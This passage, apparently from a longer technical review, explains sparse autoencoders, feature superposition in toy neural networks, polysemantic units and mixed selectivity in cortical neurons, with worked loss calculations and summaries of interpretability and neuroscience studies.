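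Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries approach a "canonical" set of features, one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had lacked information. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and 657 of its latents had no close match in the dictionary with 768.

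Other latents in the larger dictionaries combined several from the smaller ones. To break them down, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the atoms of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It used about four of its latents to describe each atom. The latent for the Android operating system, for instance, split into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts could pick the original latent out of five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, so the original latents were not just combinations of simpler ones.

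Results also depend on the random starting weights. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues review research on this dependence in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds learn substantially different features. Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that vary between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that recur from seed to seed. Rotating the atoms on a circle would produce the same pattern, since the plane would stay the same while the directions within it would be arbitrary.

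Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data instead, comparing autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a version trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder weights and its atom both closely matched those of the same latent in the larger run. The shared fraction rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, and from 28% to 41% to 47% for the standard ReLU type. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run, so two dictionaries can reconstruct about equally well while most of their atoms differ. Some of the disagreement does go away with more data.

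None of these comparisons has a known right answer. Korznikov and colleagues created a test that does, using artificial data made from 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none despite explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

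TopK's success in the first test shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other three designs failed for some other reason. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on the number of active latents allows fewer alternative solutions. How a designer enforces sparseness may therefore matter a great deal. Even TopK missed most of the rare features in the second test, where the rarest occurred only about three times in a million samples.

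In the same study, the partly random autoencoders whose readable latents were mentioned earlier could also pass a causal test. In this test, researchers edit the latents for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still gives its language as French. Ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.73, and autoencoders whose atoms could move only slightly from random directions scored about the same. Autoencoders with completely fixed random atoms scored about 0.6. They also rebuilt the activations much less well, explaining 58% of the variance against 85% in one comparison, so learning the atoms clearly helps.

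### A dictionary that the network itself uses

Uniqueness arguably matters less when the dictionary is built into a cortex-like model. If five autoencoders describe a transformer in five different ways, researchers have to ask which description is right, if any. A network with a built-in dictionary computes with one particular set of atoms, even if another set would have been just as good.

This reply shows that the built-in units still describe the network faithfully. If the units are "animal" and the merged dog unit, a later unit that must detect any animal can read the first with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of 0.71. A cat then gives 1 × 1 = 1, and a dog gives 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. A researcher can work out from the two weights exactly how the network reconstructs the concept. Absorption is therefore part of how this network works, whereas in an added dictionary it is an error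 in the description.

Faithfulness does not make a unit readable, however. An ordinary transformer also uses its neurons as units, and most of them are hard to read. The reply therefore depends on the network's dictionary being readable, even if other dictionaries are possible. A dictionary of edges probably is readable, because every alternative set of edges is about equally easy to describe, but a dictionary of hierarchical concepts may not be. The true label of the animal unit is "animals other than dogs". If two hundred kinds of animal have their own units, the label becomes "animals without their own unit", which nobody can use without a list of the two hundred exceptions. Anyone who monitors that unit to check whether the network has detected an animal will miss all two hundred kinds.

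Researchers may also have to label each trained copy of a cortex-like model separately, because two copies trained from different random seeds could each be faithful and still divide the world into different features. The seed studies make this likely for autoencoders, but a model whose other objectives also constrain its units might be more consistent across seeds.

Designers can push the dictionary towards human concepts. Tang and colleagues add a penalty that pulls some of an autoencoder's atoms and encoder weights towards known directions. They anchored 30 latents to labelled image categories, using each category's average vector from the image model CLIP. With a TopK autoencoder, the average similarity between a category and its closest latent rose from 0.52 to 0.85. The same penalty could apply to a built-in dictionary, but designers would have to choose the concepts in advance, as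 they do for concept bottleneck models.

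## Superposition: when features share units

A sparse objective can give every feature its own unit only if the layer has enough units. With too few, a network must either ignore some features or represent several with the same units. Elhage and colleagues built their toy models to see which happens, and found that it depends largely on how often each feature occurs.

### The toy model

The input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a set probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network passes the list through a narrow layer with d dimensions, where d is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

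h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature in the narrow layer, and h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's column, adds a bias and applies ReLU. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

Directions at right angles don't affect one another's readouts, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d such directions. Any further feature must overlap with others, so its presence changes their readouts. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

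In one experiment, a network had five dimensions in which to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it represented more than five by letting them overlap, starting with the less important ones. A version without the final ReLU never did this, however rare the features were.

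The smallest case of superposition has two features and one dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work it out exactly in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores the first feature as +1 and the second as −1 in a single hidden value h, then reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| Features present | h | Readout of first | Readout of second |
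|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

The code fails only when both features are present, which has probability p². Both readouts are then wrong by 1, so the average squared error is 2p². If the network instead stores the first feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the second, the error is p. For features present in 10% of inputs, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 with one feature ignored. At 1%, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, or below one third if the network outputs the ignored feature's average value instead of zero. Sharing needs a nonlinear readout, because the best linear one recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

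### Why rarer features get less room

As features become rarer, the average error from having two features share a unit falls faster than the average error from ignoring one of them, because sharing causes an error only when both are present.

The same reasoning applies to larger arrangements, such as the three atoms 120 degrees apart that a simple encoder got wrong earlier. If only one is present at a time, it can be read out exactly, because ReLU removes the other two readouts of −0.5. But if all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and h is zero, so no readout can distinguish this case from one where no atom is present.

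A network that stores five equally important features in two dimensions, each present in 5% of inputs, arranges them as a pentagon. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so each feature adds about 0.31 to its neighbours' readouts. The network removes part of this interference with a small negative bias and lengthens the directions to make up for the bias. When Elhage and colleagues varied how common one of the five features was, the other four moved away from it as it became more common and closer as it became rarer. Placing other features close to a rare one does little harm, because the rare feature seldom interferes with them and the network seldom has to reconstruct it. Once that feature was rare enough, the network dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs.

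These changes are abrupt, which Elhage and colleagues find encouraging. If superposition appears at a sharp boundary, every model may have settings that prevent it entirely, and the question is how much worse the model would perform with them.

Which features share space also depends on which occur together. In the toy models, features that tended to occur together took directions at right angles where there was room, while features that never occurred together often took opposite directions. This may be why polysemantic units combine unrelated things. Korean text and HTTP requests, for example, rarely appear in the same passage, so a unit that responds to both seldom causes confusion.

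Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove how large the benefit of sharing can be in a similar model. They give all features equal importance and replace the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. Without sharing, d dimensions can reduce the squared error by an amount proportional to pd. With sharing and the cube, the reduction is proportional to pd³, provided that p is below roughly 1/d³ and there are more than d³ features. Ten dimensions can then reduce the error as much as 1,000 would without sharing, up to a constant factor. For more common features, their upper and lower bounds don't match, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

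*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) measures superposition in trained networks by estimating the number of features. The method trains a sparse autoencoder and calculates each latent's share of the total activity. It then converts the entropy of these shares, which is higher when activity is spread more evenly, into an effective number of features. Eight equally active latents count as eight features, so a layer of four neurons would have two features per neuron. If one latent had half the activity and the other seven split the rest evenly, the count would fall to 5.3.

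The estimates correlated at 0.94 with the true values in toy models. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks had at most about one feature per neuron, probably because their inputs weren't sparse. In the language model Pythia-70M, the feature count peaked in the early layers. Because the method depends on a sparse autoencoder, merged or missing latents would distort these figures.

### From shared directions to shared units

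The narrow layer in the basic toy model has no activation function, so nothing ties features to its individual units. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained networks with ReLU in the hidden layer as well. With ten features and five units, the features lined up with the units. Each unit represented one feature when features were common, but units represented several when features were rare.

Elhage and colleagues found both monosemantic and polysemantic units in a network that had to calculate the absolute values of 100 features with 40 units. The units for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many others had one main feature with a large weight and several minor ones with small weights. The strongest activations of such a unit all come from its main feature, so a researcher who looked only at those activations would conclude that the unit had one meaning. Elhage and colleagues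 note that researchers have described neurons like this in real language models.

Whether units share features also depends on how heavily the loss penalizes large errors. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 units to apply ReLU to each of 100 features, each present in 2% of inputs. When trained on squared error, the network handled half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well. Each feature activated five to seven units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features. This resembles the sparse code for 100 objects in ten units.

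Every tested exponent above 2, from 2.5 to 8, led to features sharing units. Higher exponents penalize one large error more than several small ones. Ignoring one feature and being wrong by 1 gives a loss of 1 under either squared error or the fourth power. Being wrong by 0.5 on four features gives a loss of 4 × 0.25 = 1 under squared error but only 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 under the fourth power.

Features can share units even when a network is trained with squared error, as they did in Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network. One difference is that this network had a ReLU at its output, which could remove interference, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network had a linear readout.

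### Wide layers and narrow pathways

A network tends to share units among features more when the features are rare in the data, and less when training penalizes the units' activity. Elhage and colleagues report that an L1 penalty on the hidden layer easily removes superposition from their toy models, but at a higher loss. Roughly speaking, the network drops the features below a certain level of importance. They expect a small penalty to raise the loss very little, because the loss barely changes when sharing falls slightly below its best level.

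Removing superposition entirely from a language model would probably require many more units. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example. Language models have learned about several of them, although their names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens. Giving a unit to every person mentioned that rarely would require an enormous layer.

They argue that the real constraint is computation, not the number of units. If only active units needed computation, replacing a shared unit with several dedicated ones would require no extra computation. Mixture-of-experts models partly achieve this by running only some blocks of units on each input, so Elhage and colleagues predicted that these models would have less superposition. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this. The nearest evidence they cite is from Kong and colleagues (2026), who split units into several with fewer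 connections each, keeping the total number of connections the same. On logic tasks, units became less polysemantic and accuracy rose, though splitting the connections at random worked nearly as well.

A layer modelled on V1 has more units than inputs and penalizes activity, so it should avoid superposition if its units also outnumber the features. Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger studied a comparable case in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They mixed 512 features, of which eight were present at once on average, at random into 64 numbers. These numbers were a narrow pathway into a wider layer of ReLU units, which they trained with squared error to help recover the original 512 features.

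With 1,024 units, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but their units differed greatly in how readable they were. At low rates, many units responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features each had one unit that responded only to that feature, five had two such units, and the other four had units that responded almost only to them.

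Jermyn and colleagues steered training towards the readable solution by giving the units an initial bias of about −1, so that none was active at first. This worked at every learning rate they tested. It produced about as many monosemantic units as their best L1 penalty, with a lower loss. In a spiking network like SAILnet, high initial thresholds might have a similar effect.

Adding units also helped. It lowered the loss until there were as many units as features, then mainly increased the number of monosemantic units. With 256 to 512 units, the networks started with a negative bias had more monosemantic units but performed slightly worse than the others. With more than 512, they performed slightly better. In this model, then, making units monosemantic hurt performance slightly, and only when units were scarce.

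The narrow pathway still affected the wide layer in two ways. First, even the most readable networks kept a group of highly polysemantic units, about as many as there were numbers in the pathway (33 for a pathway of 32, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128). Together, these units passed on a rough linear copy of the input, which adjusted the network's confidence in its output. Second, monosemantic units began to disappear when inputs contained about 16 features on average, a quarter of the pathway's width, and almost none were left at 128, twice its width.

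Researchers cannot read the pathway unit by unit, because it carries 512 features in 64 numbers. In a cortex-like hierarchy, they would have to read the wide layers at either end instead.

The minimum width of the pathway depends on how the next layer reads it. Shi and colleagues compare two kinds of readout for inputs with k features present at once. For a single linear readout to work on every combination, the width must grow almost as fast as k², so doubling k roughly quadruples it. If the readout instead searches for a sparse explanation of each input, and the mixing is suitable, the width only needs to grow in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. Competition between units performs this kind of search, so a cortex-like model has an advantage over one that reads its pathways in a single pass. Sparse coding did this in practice when it recovered edge-like units from random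 mixtures of pixels.

### One active unit with two meanings

More units and a penalty on activity may not be enough to give each unit one meaning. Bricken and colleagues at first thought they would be, and trained language models with increasingly sparse activity, in the extreme case allowing only one active unit at a time. This eliminates superposition because features can no longer be combinations of active units, but individual units still had several meanings.

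They explain this with four features, A, B, C and D, which are equally likely and never occur together. Each feature predicts a different next token. The model has one unit, which is either on or off, so it can make only two predictions. Its loss is cross-entropy, which is standard for language models and equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

Suppose the unit fires for A alone. When it fires, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has no loss. In the other three quarters of cases, the model divides its prediction equally among three tokens, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is 0.75 × ln 3 = 0.82. If the unit fires for A or B, the model always divides its prediction between two equally likely tokens, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training therefore favours the unit with two meanings.

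Bricken and colleagues add that squared error need not have this effect, and the same example shows why. Squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. With three equally likely tokens, the error is (2/3)² + 2 × (1/3)² = 0.67, so a unit that fires for A alone has an average error of 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50. With two equally likely tokens, the error is 2 × (1/2)² = 0.50, so squared error favours neither unit.

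If one feature is more common than the others, the comparison changes again:

| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Cross-entropy, A alone | Cross-entropy, A or B | Squared error, A alone | Squared error, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4, then 0.2 each | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 0.5, then 0.17 each | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

In this example, cross-entropy depends only on how evenly the unit divides the inputs, not on which features it groups together. When A has probability 0.4, firing for A alone divides the inputs 40 to 60 and firing for A or B divides them 60 to 40, so cross-entropy is equal in both cases. Squared error is already lower at that point when the unit fires for A alone, because getting the most common feature exactly right reduces the error more.

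Bricken and colleagues conclude that changes to the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. Such changes could still make it more monosemantic, which is the aim of language models built with the SoLU activation function or with mostly zero weights. Bricken and colleagues' example depends on having fewer units than features. With four units, each feature could have its own, the loss would be zero, and sharing units would have no benefit. A language model probably has far more features than units, so it could not give each feature its own.

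A cortex-like model that rebuilds sensory input has a different objective, so the example needs adjusting. Suppose the four features are patterns of length 1 at right angles to each other, still equally likely and never present together, and the model has a single atom. If the atom is pattern A, the squared error is 0 for A and 1 for each of the others, which averages 0.75. If the atom lies halfway between A and B, the error is 0.5 for those two and 1 for C and D, which also averages 0.75.

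The sparseness penalty breaks the tie. The unit for A has an activation of 1 on a quarter of inputs, so its average activation is 0.25. The shared unit has an activation of 0.71 on half of them, so its average is 0.35. The sparse coding objective therefore favours the unit with one meaning, while the next-token objective favours the shared unit.

In the earlier example of dogs and animals, the same penalty favoured a merged atom because the two properties occurred together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), a theoretical study of sparse autoencoders, supports this distinction. It traces their polysemanticity to features that often occur together, even if they are statistically independent. Two independent features that are each present in 80% of inputs occur together in 64%, so merging them can often reduce activity. According to the study, the merging results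 from requiring both accuracy and sparseness, as a sparse coding objective does.

### Adding labels and rewards

A useful model would probably have to do more than rebuild its input, and additional objectives can change the result. Suppose we add a cross-entropy loss for naming the feature, with weight μ. With four equally likely features, the shared unit lowers the cross-entropy by 0.13 and raises the average activity by 0.10, compared with a unit for one feature. The reconstruction error is the same, so the shared unit gives a lower total loss when 0.13μ is greater than 0.10λ. With λ at 0.1, as in earlier examples, μ only has to exceed about 0.08. If A is twice as common as each of the others, the cross-entropy is the same for both units, but the reconstruction error and average activity are lower with the unit for A alone.

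Labels that are broader than the features create a stronger incentive for features to share a unit. Suppose A and B both mean "turn left", and C and D both mean "turn right". A unit that fires for A or B predicts the turn perfectly, while a unit for A alone leaves a cross-entropy of 0.48. A reward for turning the correct way should have a similar effect, since the network gains nothing from telling A and B apart. The shared unit has one meaning in terms of the task, "turn left", but someone looking at the inputs that activate it might see two unrelated patterns.

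Extra units reduce the incentive in both cases. If A and B have their own units, a later layer can add them together to determine when to turn left, and the features remain separate in the sparse layer. A designer could also apply the labels or rewards only to later layers and train the sparse layer on reconstruction alone, but the sparse layer might then drop details needed for the task.

### Sharing by accident

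A layer can end up with polysemantic units even when it has at least as many units as features and no incentive to share them. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on how this happens. At the start of training, random weights can place several features closest to the same unit. Noise or a sparseness penalty can then keep them there by concentrating each feature on the unit where it started, even though the penalty is meant to separate features. Lecomte and colleagues prove this for simplified networks and also observe it in trained ones.

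Some accidental sharing is likely even in a large layer. If 100 features were each assigned to one of 1,000 units at random, about five pairs would share a unit, because there are 4,950 pairs and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing. With 10,000 units, the expected number falls to about half a pair. Real training isn't this random, and reconstruction errors may move some of the features to separate units. But the calculation suggests that a designer who wants no accidental sharing needs many more units than features, or a way to detect shared units during training and reset them.

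## Mixed selectivity: neurons that combine variables

The fourth premise is that a model's computation does not need units that mix variables. In the toy models, features share units to save space or by accident, and adding enough units can largely prevent this. But neuroscientists think mixed selectivity exists in the cortex because responding to combinations of variables is useful in itself. If so, a designer can't get rid of mixing by adding units.

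### Pure, linear and nonlinear

Suppose an animal looks at shapes that are either red or blue and either square or triangular. Let a be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and let b be 1 for a square and 0 for a triangle. One formula covers a neuron's average firing rate for all four shapes:

r = r₀ + w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab

A neuron has pure selectivity if it responds to colour alone or to shape alone, so that only w₁ or only w₂ is nonzero. In linear mixed selectivity, w₁ and w₂ are both nonzero but w₃ is zero, so red adds the same number of spikes to a square as to a triangle. In nonlinear mixed selectivity, w₃ is nonzero too. For example, suppose a neuron fires 5 times a second for a blue triangle, 9 times for a red triangle and 7 times for a blue square. If its selectivity is linear, it will fire 11 times a second for a red square. If it fires 15 times instead, its selectivity is nonlinear, with w₃ =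 4.

*Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* sorts neurons this way, by fitting their firing rates first without the product term and then with it. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) uses the terms differently, counting linear mixtures as pure selectivity.

Mixed selectivity can occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that features at right angles to each other can still lie at an angle to the neurons' axes, so each neuron responds to several features. A sparseness penalty discourages this linear mixing, as the earlier example of two rotated units showed. Nonlinear mixing is harder to remove because some tasks depend on it.

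### The exclusive-or problem

Suppose the animal gets a reward for choosing a shape that is red or square, but not both (a rule called exclusive-or). A downstream neuron that receives a and b can calculate w₁a + w₂b and fire if the total exceeds a threshold. To follow the rule, it must fire for the red triangle, where the total is w₁, and for the blue square, where it is w₂. It must not fire for the blue triangle, where the total is 0, or for the red square, where it is w₁ + w₂. No weights achieve this, because the first two totals have the same sum as the last two, so the first two cannot both exceed the threshold while neither of the last two does.

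Adding more pure neurons doesn't help. Linear mixtures don't help either, because a weighted sum of them is still just a weighted sum of a and b. But a single neuron that fires only for red squares solves the problem. Its activity is ab, and the downstream neuron can now calculate a + b − 2ab:

| Shape | a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue triangle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red triangle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
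| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This layer has three neurons for two variables, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain the mixing.

A weighted sum of pure neurons can implement 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules for two variables, all but exclusive-or and its opposite. The proportion drops quickly as variables are added, to 104 of 256 rules for three variables and 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3%, for four. Fifteen neurons, one for each of the four variables and each combination of them, would make all 65,536 rules available.

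A network could have each unit in one layer represent a single variable and combine the variables in the next layer, but that next layer would then contain the mixed units. Avoiding them entirely requires a readout that does more than add up its inputs and apply a threshold.

Mice appear to use such signals. In the task described in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, they had to choose the direction given by the exclusive-or of an earlier cue and a current one to get a reward. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about that direction when the mice chose wrongly than when they chose correctly. The drop was smaller in V1. The compared trials had identical cues, so differences in what the mice saw cannot explain the result.

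### Prefrontal neurons and mistakes

The best-known evidence for mixing comes from a 2013 *Nature* study by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues. They analysed recordings from 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, a region involved in planning and following rules. The monkeys saw two pictures from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember them in order. In some blocks of trials, they judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In others, they had to find the two pictures in a group of three and look at them in the same order. The twelve possible sequences and two kinds of test made 24 conditions.

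Many neurons responded to mixtures of picture, position in the sequence and kind of test. Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the population's responses filled. If every neuron had been pure or a linear mixture, the responses could have filled at most eight: one for the baseline, one for the kind of test and three for each of the two pictures. The estimate was close to the maximum of 24, one for each condition. At the maximum, a weighted sum of the responses can divide the 24 conditions into two groups in any of the more than 16 million possible ways, so a downstream neuron could learn almost any rule by changing only its own weights.

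The number of dimensions fell when the monkeys made mistakes in the recall test, although the same neurons still showed which pictures the animals had seen. Rigotti and colleagues traced the fall to the nonlinear part of the mixing. The link between fewer dimensions and mistakes is still a correlation, since a lapse of attention could cause both.

Mixing may also change with practice. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares random mixing with "minimal" selectivity in an exclusive-or task about colour and shape. An earlier preprint of that work, by Michał Wójcik and colleagues, reported that prefrontal activity was at first randomly mixed and high-dimensional, then became simpler and more selective for the rule as the monkeys learned it. A neuron that responds to the exclusive-or of colour and shape mixes those two variables nonlinearly, but it tracks only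 one variable that matters for the task, and a person could label it easily.

Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends on which variables researchers list, as with the units in Chan's multiplying network. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, warn that this can bias researchers. They may describe a neuron as selective if it responds to position, even though position has a horizontal and a vertical part, but as mixed if it responds to position and context, because those two variables are less similar in meaning.

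### Mixing as protection against noise

Johnston and colleagues give a reason for mixing that applies even if no task depends on the combinations. Their stimuli have K features, each with n possible values. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one combination of O values, and every such combination has its own neuron. Order 1 is pure selectivity. With C(K, O) for the number of ways to choose O features from K, they derive

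number of neurons = C(K, O) × nᴼ

energy = C(K, O)

(smallest distance)² = 2 × C(K − 1, O − 1)

Energy is the sum of the neurons' squared firing rates, with each active neuron firing at a rate of 1. The smallest distance is the gap between the population's responses to the two stimuli that are hardest to tell apart. Dividing the third quantity by the second gives 2O/K. For the same energy, more mixing therefore moves the responses further apart, and it takes more noise to confuse them. The results for six features with ten values each are:

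| Order | Neurons | Active for one stimulus | Share active | Squared distance per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure) | 60 | 6 | 10% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 15 | 1% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001% | 2 |

Johnston and colleagues found that mixed codes often make orders of magnitude fewer decoding errors than pure codes with the same number of spikes. The main drawback is that mixed codes need more neurons. Their errors can also be worse. A typical error with pure neurons gets one of the six features wrong, whereas in a mixed code with one neuron per stimulus, every wrong answer is equally likely and most have little in common with the right one.

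The protection against noise comes from the extra dimensions, not from sparseness. Johnston and colleagues note that rotating the responses can make nearly every neuron active for every stimulus while keeping the distances between responses exactly the same. A dense, unreadable mixture therefore resists noise as well as a layer of narrow combination neurons does. A sparseness penalty would favor the narrow neurons because they need less total activity.

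Noise is less of a problem for most artificial networks because their units calculate almost exactly. A designer who isn't using noisy hardware has little reason to add mixed units for reliability, but the exclusive-or problem remains.

### How selective mixed neurons should be

In 2013, Omri Barak, Rigotti and Stefano Fusi studied how often mixed neurons should fire. In their model, a layer of neurons receives random connections from neurons that carry separate information, such as a stimulus and its context. Each neuron in the layer fires if its total input exceeds a threshold, so a higher threshold makes it respond to fewer input patterns. The layer has to respond differently to different combinations of this information (discrimination) and similarly to noisy versions of the same combination (generalisation).

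A simplified calculation shows how these goals conflict. Suppose each neuron's total input follows a bell curve. Let the totals have a correlation of 0.9 for two noisy versions of one combination and 0.5 for two combinations that share one of their two variables. Of the neurons that fire for the first input, the following shares also fire for the second:

| Share of inputs that activate a neuron | Noisy version of the same combination | Combination with one variable in common |
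|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 67% |
| 10% | 69% | 32% |
| 1% | 54% | 13% |

Ideally, the second column would be high and the third low, but making neurons more selective lowers both. Barak and colleagues found that neurons worked best when they responded to about 10% of inputs, in all the realistic situations they analysed.

Sparse activity and high-dimensional mixing are therefore compatible, as Panzeri, Macke and colleagues point out in their review *Neural population coding* (2015). But extreme sparseness is risky. If only one of the roughly 2,000 cells in a fly's smell memory centre responded to each odour, the fly would miss an odour entirely whenever its cell failed to respond (*Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*).

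The 10% figure doesn't apply to every task or every kind of connection. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* finds that smooth control of movement needs much denser activity than telling random stimuli apart. According to *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, random connections into a larger layer amplify noise, especially when that layer's activity is sparse. Connections that reflect the structure of the input reduce this amplification, which favours a sparse layer whose connections are trained rather than random.

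### How common mixing is

Researchers have disagreed about how common mixing is, partly because they studied different animals, brain areas and tasks. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, all recorded during the same task. Outside the primary sensory areas, they rarely found groups of neurons within a region that encoded information in the same way. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, an account by Columbia's Zuckerman Institute of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, adds that neurons rarely duplicate one another. A neuron's responses revealed its region with surprising accuracy, but it was difficult to work out which variables a single neuron encoded.

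This suggests that a cortex-like model would have readable units near the input and mixed ones further up. The difficulty of reading single neurons is stronger evidence for this than the lack of groups, because a layer in which each neuron stood for a different, clearly defined combination of variables would also have no groups.

Some areas lie between the two extremes. Vaccari and colleagues review recordings from a paralysed patient who imagined or attempted movements of the hand or shoulder. In the anterior intraparietal area, separate groups of neurons represented the two body parts. Within each group, neurons mixed the side of the body with whether the movement was imagined or attempted. Vaccari and colleagues warn that some neurons that appear to respond to only one variable may not have been tested on enough others, which is the same problem as with concept cells.

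### Evidence for neurons with one variable

Some neurons well beyond V1 do appear to track single variables. In 2021, Irina Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE, an autoencoder whose objective limits how much information its latents carry, on pictures of faces. This limit encourages each latent to track a separate factor, such as age or gender. They compared the latents with 159 neurons in a macaque face patch, an area that responds mainly to faces. Single neurons matched single latents more closely than units in image classifiers or the dimensions of a hand-designed face model. The researchers could reconstruct new faces from the activity of a handful of neurons.

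This supports the premise, but only for faces, in a brain area specialised for them. The monkeys only had to look at the pictures. A task in which the right response depended on a combination of age and gender would have been a harder test.

In 2019, Junya Hirokawa and colleagues found groups of similar neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats making choices that depended on what they smelled and the rewards on offer. Each group matched one variable in a model of the rats' decisions, such as confidence, which itself combines several things the experimenters controlled. They proposed that neurons in the frontal cortex form a sparse, overcomplete representation of the features the region needs, much as Olshausen and Field had proposed for V1.

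Results from other areas are less clear. In Leite, Adeli and colleagues' *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* (2024), macaques searched a grid of coloured disks for one that gave a reward. The recordings came from the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that controls eye movements. Of 113 neurons, 25 specialised in a single factor, such as whether the monkey had already looked at a disk. Another 13 tracked a combination that reflects a disk's expected value, 13 changed what they encoded over time and four encoded arbitrary mixtures. The other 58 fitted no category. Leite and colleagues tuned the sorting rules by hand, so the proportions are approximate.

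There is also a theoretical argument for pure tuning. In 2022, James Whittington and colleagues proved that two constraints push neurons towards tracking one factor each. The first is that firing rates cannot be negative, and the second is that both activity and connections use energy. Their theory also predicts mixing when the factors are entangled. The theorem by Zhou and Klindt uses similar constraints. It requires exactly as many units as hidden variables, and it assumes that the probability of each label depends on a weighted sum of those variables. Exclusive-or labels violate this last assumption, so the theorem and the exclusive-or argument do not contradict each other.

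Zhou and Klindt also looked for signs of shared, single-variable neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the region that contains the face patches. They compared 58 neurons from one macaque with 110 from another to test whether the more interpretable neurons were more likely to have a close match in the other animal. The correlations were positive but small (0.16 and 0.14 for the two directions of comparison), and neither was statistically significant.

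However, Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues reported in 2024 that artificial networks and brains both consistently favour certain axes when representing natural images and sounds. Purely random mixing would not produce this pattern. The finding is compatible with neurons that each represent one variable, but also with neurons that represent particular combinations of variables.

### Fitting dictionaries to recordings

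If neurons mix variables, researchers can try to separate the variables with the same methods they use on transformers. Klindt and colleagues describe their earlier work on "virtual neurons", which are weighted sums of real or artificial neurons. On average, virtual neurons responded to more coherent sets of pictures than single neurons did, both in image networks and in datasets of neural responses to pictures.

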